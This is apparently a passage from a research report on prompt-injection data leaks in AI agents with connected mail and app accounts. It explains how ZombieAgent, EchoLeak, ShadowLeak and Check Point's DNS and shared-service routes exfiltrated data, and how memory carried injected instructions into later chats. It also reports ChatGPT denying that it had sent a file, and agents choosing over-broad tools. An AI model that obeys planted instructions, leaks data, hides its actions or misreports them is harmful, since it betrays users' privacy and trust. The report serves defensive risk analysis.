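OpenAI then prohibited ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address it had been given. On 26 September, less than two months after the ShadowLeak fix, Radware reported a way around this rule. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an email that supplied a set of complete addresses, one for each letter and digit. ChatGPT could spell out private data by choosing which addresses to open, as Claude had done in the attack on Anthropic's fetch tool. The user only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail account. Radware demonstrated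 the attack mainly on Gmail but argues that other connected accounts, such as Outlook and Google Drive, could also supply data or carry planted text.

OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025. *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that OpenAI limited which links from emails the agent may open.

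A test that reran only the ShadowLeak email after the August fix would presumably have found no leaks, although ZombieAgent could still leak data from the same mailbox. Finding no leaks from a known attack shows that the developer has stopped that attack, but the route it used may still be open.

Published accounts differ on whether anyone used ZombieAgent against real users. The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that thefts had already occurred. Radware describes only its own demonstrations in its report, so the OECD entry isn't good evidence of real victims.

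### Leaks from an environment without internet access

ChatGPT runs code in a container, an isolated environment that OpenAI had blocked from connecting directly to the internet. But the security company Check Point found two ways for data to leave the container.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a leak through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The container couldn't contact websites, but it could look up their names, and a lookup can carry a small piece of data to whoever controls the name. The victim had to paste a malicious prompt into ChatGPT or use a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone else has set up with their own instructions.

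This case is relevant to user approval, although the stolen data came from chats and uploaded files rather than a connected account. ChatGPT normally shows an approval window before a custom GPT sends data to an outside service, but none appeared because the system didn't treat a name lookup as sending data. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the uploaded file anywhere, it answered no. OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on 20 February 2026.

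Check Point's other finding did involve a connected Gmail account. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that containers downloaded software through an internal OpenAI service. Containers belonging to different users couldn't contact each other directly, but they could all write to this service and read what others had written. The attacker's container could therefore leave instructions there and later collect the stolen data, without either it or the victim's container contacting the internet.

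Check Point found this route in June 2026 and published it on 8 September. The victim had to paste a malicious prompt, send a message in a shared chat that the attacker had prepared, or use a malicious custom GPT, according to CNews' *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (2026). In the demonstration, ChatGPT answered an ordinary question while reading the user's mail and passing it to the other account. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the internal service. CNews describes no thefts from real users.

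ChatGPT did show a small label, "Talked to Gmail", beside its answer. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) points out that the label appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail. The label could alert an attentive user to the theft but not prevent it.

### Which restrictions would have stopped the leaks

The table below compares the five connected-account cases with five kinds of restriction. Its entries are inferences from published reports of the attacks, because nobody has published a rerun with each restriction switched on. "No live network" means the agent's own tools can't contact outside sites. "Approval" means the user has to accept each web request and each use of a connected account. The ZombieAgent row covers the version that arrived by email.

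| Case | No live network | Read-only apps | Destination allow-list | Approval | Narrower account access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Only if it also blocks images | No | No, Copilot had one | No | Yes, if it excludes outside email |
| ShadowLeak | Yes | No | Yes, unless a listed site forwards data | Only if the user refuses the web request | Yes, if it excludes outside email |
| ZombieAgent | Yes | No | Yes, unless a listed site forwards data | Only if the user refuses the web requests | Yes, if it excludes outside email |
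| SearchLeak | Only if it also blocks images | No | No, Copilot had one | Only if the user refuses the mailbox search | Only for data it excludes |
| ChatGPT's internal service | No, the container had no direct access | No | No, the container needed the service | Only if the user refuses access to Gmail | Only for data it excludes |

Making the connected apps read-only would not have stopped any of these leaks. Each attack only read from the account, then sent the data out by another route, as in the conference invitation example.

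Cutting off the agent's web tools would have stopped two of the five leaks, and also blocking images would have stopped two more. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits both and turns off deep research, the feature that ShadowLeak attacked. The fifth leak needed no internet connection, so preventing it required OpenAI to separate its users' containers properly.

Asking for approval would have helped most where the agent did something the user hadn't requested. Someone who has only clicked a link or asked an unrelated question might refuse a sudden request to search their mail. CNews advises readers to choose the setting that always asks first for any apps they leave connected. In the ShadowLeak demonstration, the user had asked the agent to read email and check every relevant source, so one more web request would have looked normal. An approval window would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the user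 expected Copilot to read mail and the browser loaded the image without another tool call.

Excluding email from outside senders would have kept the planted text in EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the email version of ZombieAgent from reaching the model. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented EchoLeak at the time, but Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft later added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Limiting what the agent can access also protects the excluded data, even if an attack succeeds. For instance, an organisation that denied Copilot access to personnel files couldn't have lost them through EchoLeak or SearchLeak.

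Readers can't use the table to rank the restrictions by how many leaks they prevent. Researchers publish attacks that got past a product's defences, so any defence the product had appears in the table as a failure. Copilot's allow-list fails in two rows, but it may have stopped many simpler attacks that nobody wrote about. The entries marked "yes" have the opposite bias, because nobody has tried to get around those restrictions in these cases. Before September 2025, a similar table might have listed OpenAI's rule against changing addresses as a complete defence against ShadowLeak.

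### Instructions that outlast a session

Another version of ZombieAgent used ChatGPT's memory, which stores information about a user for use in later chats. OpenAI had tried to keep memory separate from connected accounts by preventing ChatGPT from using memory in a chat once that chat had used a connected account. ChatGPT also couldn't open an attacker's web address that came from memory.

Radware found that the separation worked in only one direction, since a chat could still use a connected account after reading memory. A malicious file could therefore add an instruction to memory that made ChatGPT read an email from the attacker, and ChatGPT took the web addresses from that email instead of from memory. After the user shared the file once, ChatGPT leaked data whenever the user sent a message, even in a new chat.

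*OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, describes another way to change a user's ChatGPT memories. Tenable's researchers found that an attacker could plant instructions in a website's comments, and that ChatGPT could change the memories when asked to summarise the page. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable published the advisory.

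Restricting one chat limits what the agent can do there, but not what a later chat will load from memory. For example, a user might open an untrusted file in a chat without connected accounts, reasonably assuming there is little to steal. If the file can get the agent to save instructions to memory, the agent can follow them the next day in a chat with access to the user's mail and leak it. To prevent this, developers have to stop restricted chats from saving outside instructions, or apply the restrictions to every later chat that loads the memory.

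ZombieAgent shows in practice how long-term memory can break the fresh-session condition in Dongol's proof. It also affects how testers should count leaks. A test that ends with the first chat would record none, because no data has left yet. A test that counts attacked runs would record only one success for a lasting instruction that can leak data from hundreds of later messages.

McHugh records an attack's persistence separately from how it entered. This distinction helps explain why a fix can be incomplete. OpenAI could close the web route used by ZombieAgent without deleting every instruction already saved in a user's ChatGPT memory. Such instructions can also do harm without leaking anything. In one demonstration, Radware altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

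### Why cases don't give a leak rate

One successful demonstration proves that a route existed in the tested version of a product. To estimate a leak rate for real users, researchers would also need to know how often attackers plant suitable text, how often the agent retrieves it, and how often the agent then follows its instructions. Radware's 100% figure covers only tests in which the attack email was present and the user had made a suitable request. Ravia reports that EchoLeak's email covered many topics so that Copilot would retrieve it for a wide range of questions, but gives no retrieval rate.

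Severity scores don't measure how many people lost data or how often an attack would work. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates flaws from 0 to 10, mainly by how easily an attacker can exploit them and how much damage could follow. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5, while the database gave it 7.5.

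The lack of known victims is also hard to interpret because several of these attacks left little for a victim to notice. EchoLeak's email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and ShadowLeak's request never crossed the employer's network. The companies running the products were therefore in the best position to look for thefts. This makes Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak useful evidence, although a company can only report the exploitation it has detected.

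Based on the published dates, the minimum time each route stayed open after its discovery was about four months for EchoLeak, about seven weeks for ShadowLeak and 81 days for ZombieAgent. Anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it during that time, or before the researchers discovered it.

The cases don't represent agents in general either. Researchers tend to examine popular products, where a finding will attract attention and may earn a reward. All five connected-account cases come from companies that sell security products and so have a reason to publicise striking attacks. Unsuccessful attempts are less likely to be published, although *The Framing Gap* did report that none of its 48 trials on ChatGPT produced a leak. Three of the cases involve ChatGPT and two involve Copilot, but these counts don't show which is safer. An assistant may have no published cases because few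 people have tested it.

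## Whether leak rates predict exposure through connected accounts

Someone deciding whether to connect a mailbox to an agent needs to know how likely data theft is and how much data could be stolen. These risks depend on the leak rate, but also on which accounts the agent can reach, what its permissions allow there, and how often it reads planted instructions.

### What a ChatGPT user can connect

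Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, used a crawler to collect every entry in OpenAI's public directory of ChatGPT apps on 4 May 2026. They found 888 apps. OpenAI had built 32 of them, and other companies had built the remaining 856. The directory had contained 122 apps in December 2025, and developers added 369 in March 2026.

OpenAI's own 32 connectors, which include Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, SharePoint, Slack and GitHub, offer 353 actions in total, and 29 of the connectors use OAuth. These figures cover everything people can connect, whether or not they have done so. The total also includes both actions that read data and actions that write or send it, so it isn't a count of sinks. Still, the range of possible set-ups is far wider than in the usual tests, where each group of AgentDojo accounts has 11 to 28 tools. Once a user has connected an app, ChatGPT can use it in any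 later chat, even if the user doesn't mention it.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether one app can influence how ChatGPT uses another. All the apps in a chat share the model's context, and an app can add a message to it through a function meant for follow-up questions. They built an attractions app and a hotel app. When the user asked about viewpoints in Tokyo, the attractions app returned a genuine list but added a message claiming that the user needed a hotel in Osaka. When the user later asked for hotels, ChatGPT used the hotel app to search in Osaka. In a second version, the added message made ChatGPT call the hotel app immediately, without a request from the user.

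Both versions worked on all six models tested, including GPT-5.5 Thinking, although one model needed different wording. Wang and colleagues report only whether each attack worked on each model, not how often. They also found two undocumented settings that let an app hide its message from the user and give it the same priority as a system prompt. None of the third-party apps whose code they analysed used either setting. OpenAI classed their report as out of scope for its bounty programme, and the settings still worked in May 2026.

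The attack redirected a search but stole no data. The researchers expect the same method to work for data theft but didn't test this. They never published their apps, so they didn't show that a malicious one would pass OpenAI's review. They doubt that the review offers much protection, because 157 of the 198 calls to the follow-up function in existing apps build their message while the app is running, when no reviewer can read it.

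The main consequence for a user's exposure is that a new app can bring in planted instructions as well as private data. With two connected apps, instructions planted in either one could target data in the other. With ten apps, there are 90 such combinations (10 × 9), counting each direction separately. A leak test that connects only a mailbox and a web tool doesn't cover them.

### Permissions wider than the task

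Apps also tend to hold more access than they need. Li, Tian and Jin (2026), in *OAuthHub*, installed 62 apps from the Google Workspace Marketplace, recorded which data each one requested, and judged from its description what it needed. By this measure, 50 of the apps (81%) requested too much. Developers often have no alternative. For example, a travel service that needs only flight confirmations has to request access to every email, because Gmail offers no narrower permission that would work.

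The 81% comes from ordinary apps that the researchers chose for variety rather than at random, and a short description may leave out a function that needs the extra data. The figure is therefore not an estimate for AI assistants, but assistants that connect to Gmail have to choose from the same coarse permissions.

Permissions can also last longer than the task. Seven of the 62 apps needed data only once, during installation, and another 36 needed it only when the user took an action. According to Li and colleagues, most providers still keep an app's access open until the app has gone six months without using it, and a few never end it. An agent may therefore still have access to a mailbox that someone connected for one afternoon's work when a planted instruction arrives weeks later.

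Narrower permissions would help only partly. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that an OAuth permission covers a type of action but not its details. If the user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the bank can only grant it permission to make transfers in general. When the researchers changed the amount or the recipient, OAuth-style checks let every altered call through. Permission to send email likewise doesn't specify the recipient or the contents.

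Their alternative has each server work out from the user's request exactly which call to expect. In tests, it accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 harmful calls. However, it relies on the server's language model to translate the request correctly, and the researchers assume the request is unambiguous. Until existing services adopt the system, a user's exposure depends on everything the permission allows, which is usually much more than the current task requires.

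### Agents that choose the broader tool

An agent with broad permissions might still use only the narrowest tool that works. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent three narrow tools and three broader ones, any of which could complete the task. For example, an agent could answer a question about the user's calendar with a tool that reads only the calendar, or with one that also opens mail and files. The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a scenario as over-privileged if, within five turns, the agent used a broader tool before trying all three narrow ones.

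Six of the 11 models chose a broader tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GLM-5. Models chose broader tools more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in five scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35.

These tests involved no attacker, so the rates aren't leak rates. They matter because a broad tool can put mail and files into the agent's context when the user asked only about an appointment. An attacker can then use a planted instruction to extract that data without having to make the agent search for it.

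A restriction could have a similar effect if it blocks a narrow tool and leaves a broader one available. Yang and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they used connection errors rather than refusals, but they found that instructions in the prompt gave only limited protection once tools started to fail. Removing the broader tools would prevent agents from choosing them.

### How often planted instructions occur

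A leak rate covers only attacked runs, so estimating a user's risk also requires the number of attacks. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many matches came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the matches, judging similar cases in groups. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses searched.

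Few of these injections were attempts to steal data. Many were instructions to produce nonsense, while others were meant to protect a site's content, detect bots or promote a product. Even after adding two more data sources, the researchers found only 13 injections aimed at obtaining data, on ten pages. Nine were aimed at the system prompt and four at other secrets. If all ten pages came from Common Crawl, they would be about one in 120 million of the addresses searched.

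The researchers also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models told to summarise the pages. Small models followed the injections in 4.2% of runs, and commercial models of undisclosed size did so in 0.6%. Most of the injections had nothing to do with private data, and the models had no tools, so these rates can't be used as leak rates either. Some small models also failed because the page was too long for them, and these failures count as not following the injection.

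The count is a fairly reliable minimum for recognisable injections on public pages, but a much less reliable estimate of all injections. A search for known phrases misses attacks in unfamiliar wording or other languages. The archive also contains few pages that require a login, and it can miss text that a malicious site shows only to AI agents. However, an agent that receives only a page's text wouldn't read the 5,408 injections found in technical headers.

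Google scanned Common Crawl too and likewise found only a small number of attempts at data theft, most of them crude. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious injections it detected rose by 32%. Google published no count or prevalence rate, so it is unclear how common these injections are. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

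Figures for web pages are a poor guide to exposure through email, because a planted page works only if an agent visits it, while an attacker can email a chosen person directly. Exposure through add-ons may differ from both. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, cite a count of more than 1,184 malicious add-ons in the official marketplace for OpenClaw, an agent that runs continuously on a user's computer. Estimating a user's chance of encountering one would also require the number of installations.

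### An illustrative calculation

A leak rate and a number of attacks together give the expected number of thefts:

Expected thefts = planted items read × leak rate per item

In this invented example, Maya and Tom use the same agent in the same permission mode. For each of them, the agent reads five planted items a year, and each item has a 2% chance of causing a leak. Each user can therefore expect 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 leaks a year, or one every ten years on average.

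A leak rate counts each theft once, regardless of how much data it takes. Suppose Maya has connected a folder of 40 files to her agent, and Tom has connected a mailbox of 20,000 messages to his. A single theft from either of them might take only one account number, but it could take up to all 40 of Maya's files or all 20,000 of Tom's messages, including password-reset links that could open his other accounts.

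Maya's agent would probably also read fewer planted items than Tom's, because only she can add files to her folder, while anyone can email Tom. If it reads one a year instead of five, she can expect 0.02 thefts a year, a fifth of Tom's figure.

Suppose Tom connects a chat app that can post in a channel outsiders can read. The leak rate is the share of cases with a usable route multiplied by the share of those cases in which the model obeys. Before the change, 10% of planted items had a usable route and the model obeyed in 20% of those cases, so the leak rate was 2%. The chat app raises the share with a usable route to 60%. If the model still obeys in 20% of those cases, the leak rate rises to 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%.

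| Invented case | Planted items a year | Leak rate per item | Expected thefts a year | Most that one theft could take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, one folder | 5 | 2% | 0.1 | 40 files |
| Maya, if fewer attacks reach her | 1 | 2% | 0.02 | 40 files |
| Tom, mailbox | 5 | 2% | 0.1 | 20,000 messages |
| Tom, mailbox and chat app | 5 | 12% | 0.6 | 20,000 messages and his chat history |

The expected number of thefts from Tom has risen sixfold, although the model, the mode and the attacks against him are the same. The true increase could be larger, because the chat app may also bring in planted messages. If the mailbox had no way to send data out before the chat app was connected, a leak rate of zero would have been correct then, but the connection would have made it positive. Dongol's proof likewise shows that two tools can leak together when neither leaks alone.

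### Predicting which mode is safer

A leak rate could support the modest prediction that the mode with fewer leaks in a test will also have fewer in use. Singh and Srinivasa's results fit this prediction. In both their pilot and their larger set of tasks, the agent disclosed the most secrets with no restriction, fewer with a destination rule, and none without network access.

This order is also to be expected because, if one mode allows only some of the actions that another allows, every leak possible under the stricter mode is also possible under the looser one. This holds for any model and any wording of the attack. Leaks could still happen more often under the stricter mode, though, because an agent that can't use a narrow tool might turn to a broader one and bring more private data into its working text than it would have under the looser mode.

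The order is less reliable for protections that depend on a model's judgement. In the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues, Spotlighting had the lowest attack success rate of seven defences on GPT-5 Mini and the highest on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results varied between searches, so chance may explain part of this reversal.

Niu and colleagues ran 406 attack tasks on complete agent platforms, OpenClaw and two related ones, using five models and simulated Google accounts. They planted made-up credentials and checked nine places where these could appear, including the agent's replies, outgoing messages, memory and logs. SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with added defences, reduced attack success for the GPT-5 models, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro it made the agent more vulnerable to two of the four types of attack, those involving text planted in documents and those involving stored memory and settings. An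 attacker may be unable to reach some of the places checked, such as a log on the user's computer, so these results don't directly measure theft.

The accounts a user connects can also change which permission mode is safer. Suppose one mode removes web access but lets apps send messages, while another makes apps read-only but allows web access. The first is safer against an attack that sends data through a web address, and the second is safer against one that posts data in a chat channel. Because each mode allows something the other blocks, a test that uses a single route can't establish which is better for a particular user.

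### Predicting the proportional reduction

A more ambitious prediction is that a mode which reduces leaks by 80% in a test will reduce them by 80% in use. The percentage depends on which routes the attacks take:

Proportional reduction = thefts through routes that the mode closes ÷ all thefts without the mode

Using a test's leak rate to predict a user's exposure assumes that a blocked attack doesn't switch to another route. If 90 of 100 thefts in a test leave through the web, a mode that blocks only the web reduces thefts by 90%. For a user whose agent has no other way to send data out, the reduction would be 100%. For a user with a connected chat app, it could fall to zero if attackers learn to use the app instead. The mix of routes also largely explains why Singh and Srinivasa's destination rule gave a bigger reduction in their pilot than in their larger set of tasks.

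The percentage reduction also varies with the model. On OpenClaw, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 70% of tasks, and SeClaw cut this to 22%, a reduction of 69%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was already close to 22% on every platform, and SeClaw barely lowered it. Niu and colleagues attribute part of the GPT-5.4 improvement to features that SeClaw leaves out, such as add-ons that run inside the agent's own program. Attacks through these add-ons succeeded every time on the platforms that allowed them, whatever the model. Leaving the add-ons out removes this risk, but anyone who relies on one would lose it.

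A reduction in attacks measured on an older model may also not apply to newer ones. Shavit's rules greatly reduced attacks recorded on GPT-4o, but no attack succeeded in his 20 undefended runs with GPT-5.2.

Results for a model also differ from results for the product built around it. Anthropic's published safeguards reduced attack success by 27% in one test of an agent operating a computer, 83% in a browser extension and 98% in a later browser test. The models, attacks and number of attempts differed, so these percentages don't establish which safeguards were best, but they vary enough that a result from one product is a poor guide to another.

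A proportional reduction in leaks is most likely to carry over from tests to connected accounts when code blocks a fixed set of leak routes and the attack goals stay the same. AgentDojo's tool filter is the clearest example, because its estimated reduction stays almost the same even if the model always obeys the attacker. The reduction could still be smaller if an attacker chooses goals that need only the remaining tools.

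### Predicting the risk to one user

An absolute risk, such as Tom's 0.1 thefts a year, is the hardest prediction to support because it requires both the leak rate for his agent and accounts and the number of planted items the agent will read.

The leak rate alone can greatly underestimate or overestimate exposure. CAISI's best new attack on AgentDojo succeeded about seven times as often as the strongest previously known attack, so someone facing the same number of attacks would expect about seven times as many to succeed. A product's other defences can lower exposure. For example, *The Framing Gap* recorded no leaks in 48 trials of ChatGPT with pages that had often made GPT-4o leak data.

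Even a product test with no leaks leaves a wide range of possible leak rates. The upper limit for those 48 trials is 7.4%, which, with five planted items a year, would allow up to 0.37 expected thefts annually. To lower that limit to 0.01 thefts a year, or one per century, a tester would need to show that the leak rate is below 0.2%. By the Wilson formula, that would take about 1,900 independent runs without a leak. The runs would also have to resemble the attacks the user faces and the accounts the user has connected.

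The number of planted items is even less certain. An agent that opened 100 randomly chosen pages a day would read 36,500 a year. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, about 0.3 of those pages would contain any recognisable injection, and about 0.0003 would contain one aimed at theft, or one every 3,300 years. But neither users nor attackers choose pages at random, and a single targeted email would exceed the estimate for a whole year.

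Khodayari and colleagues therefore provide some evidence that an agent reading ordinary web pages rarely encountered open attempts at data theft in late 2025, but almost no evidence about how often such attempts would appear in a mailbox in late 2026. A mail provider could produce a better estimate by counting the injections it detects in incoming mail, although the count would exclude any that its detector missed.

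### Whether leak rates are useful despite this

The argument for using leak rates is that they measure the part of the risk a developer can control. Developers can't control how many attacks occur or which accounts people connect, but if those stay the same, halving the leak rate halves the expected thefts. Developers can compare leak rates before release, without waiting for real thefts that may never be discovered.

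A high leak rate is also stronger evidence that a mode is unsafe than a low rate is that a mode is safe. If simple, fixed attacks often obtain private data from a product with its normal defences on, an attacker who revises them should do at least as well. But a low rate may mean only that the tester used weak attacks.

Nobody can test every combination of apps that users connect. The 888 apps in ChatGPT's directory form 393,828 possible pairs, before counting larger groups, and the number grows as developers add apps. A partial solution is to group apps by whether they supply private data, whether outsiders can put text into them, and whether outsiders can see what the agent writes there. OpenAI's risk grading for administrators already works partly this way. A tester could then try each combination of these roles instead of each pair of apps. This would miss flaws in individual apps, such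 as the forwarding services used to steal data from Copilot.

Another objection is that leak tests rarely include certain kinds of attack. Chu sorted security papers by the part of an agent they studied and by how quickly the attack took effect. Only nine of 144 classifications were for attacks that involve the higher levels, such as groups of agents or marketplaces for add-ons, and that also develop across sessions or lie hidden in a model. One person made the classifications, so the exact count is uncertain. The objection still holds for a user whose agent has many connected apps and a long-term memory. Better analysis of existing leak rates can't answer it, so researchers would have to run longer tests with more than one app.

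The final objection is that attackers respond to the leak rate. Google expects them to weigh costs against benefits. Its security engineer Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection isn't a problem developers can "solve" and move on from. If agents become easier to steal data from or gain access to more valuable accounts, people may send more attacks. A forecast that kept the number of attacks constant would then be too low, because the leak rate and the number of attacks would rise together.

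If most people switch to a mode that leaks less, each attack yields less and attackers may send fewer of them, which would further reduce users' exposure. Attackers may also look for routes that the popular mode leaves open. The effect is simpler when one person turns on a restrictive mode and everyone else keeps the default. An attacker who sends the same planted email to a million people doesn't know which mode each of them uses, so that person receives as many attacks as before, and a lower leak rate reduces their expected thefts in proportion. An attacker who targets that person can find out which apps they use and write an attack for the routes that remain.
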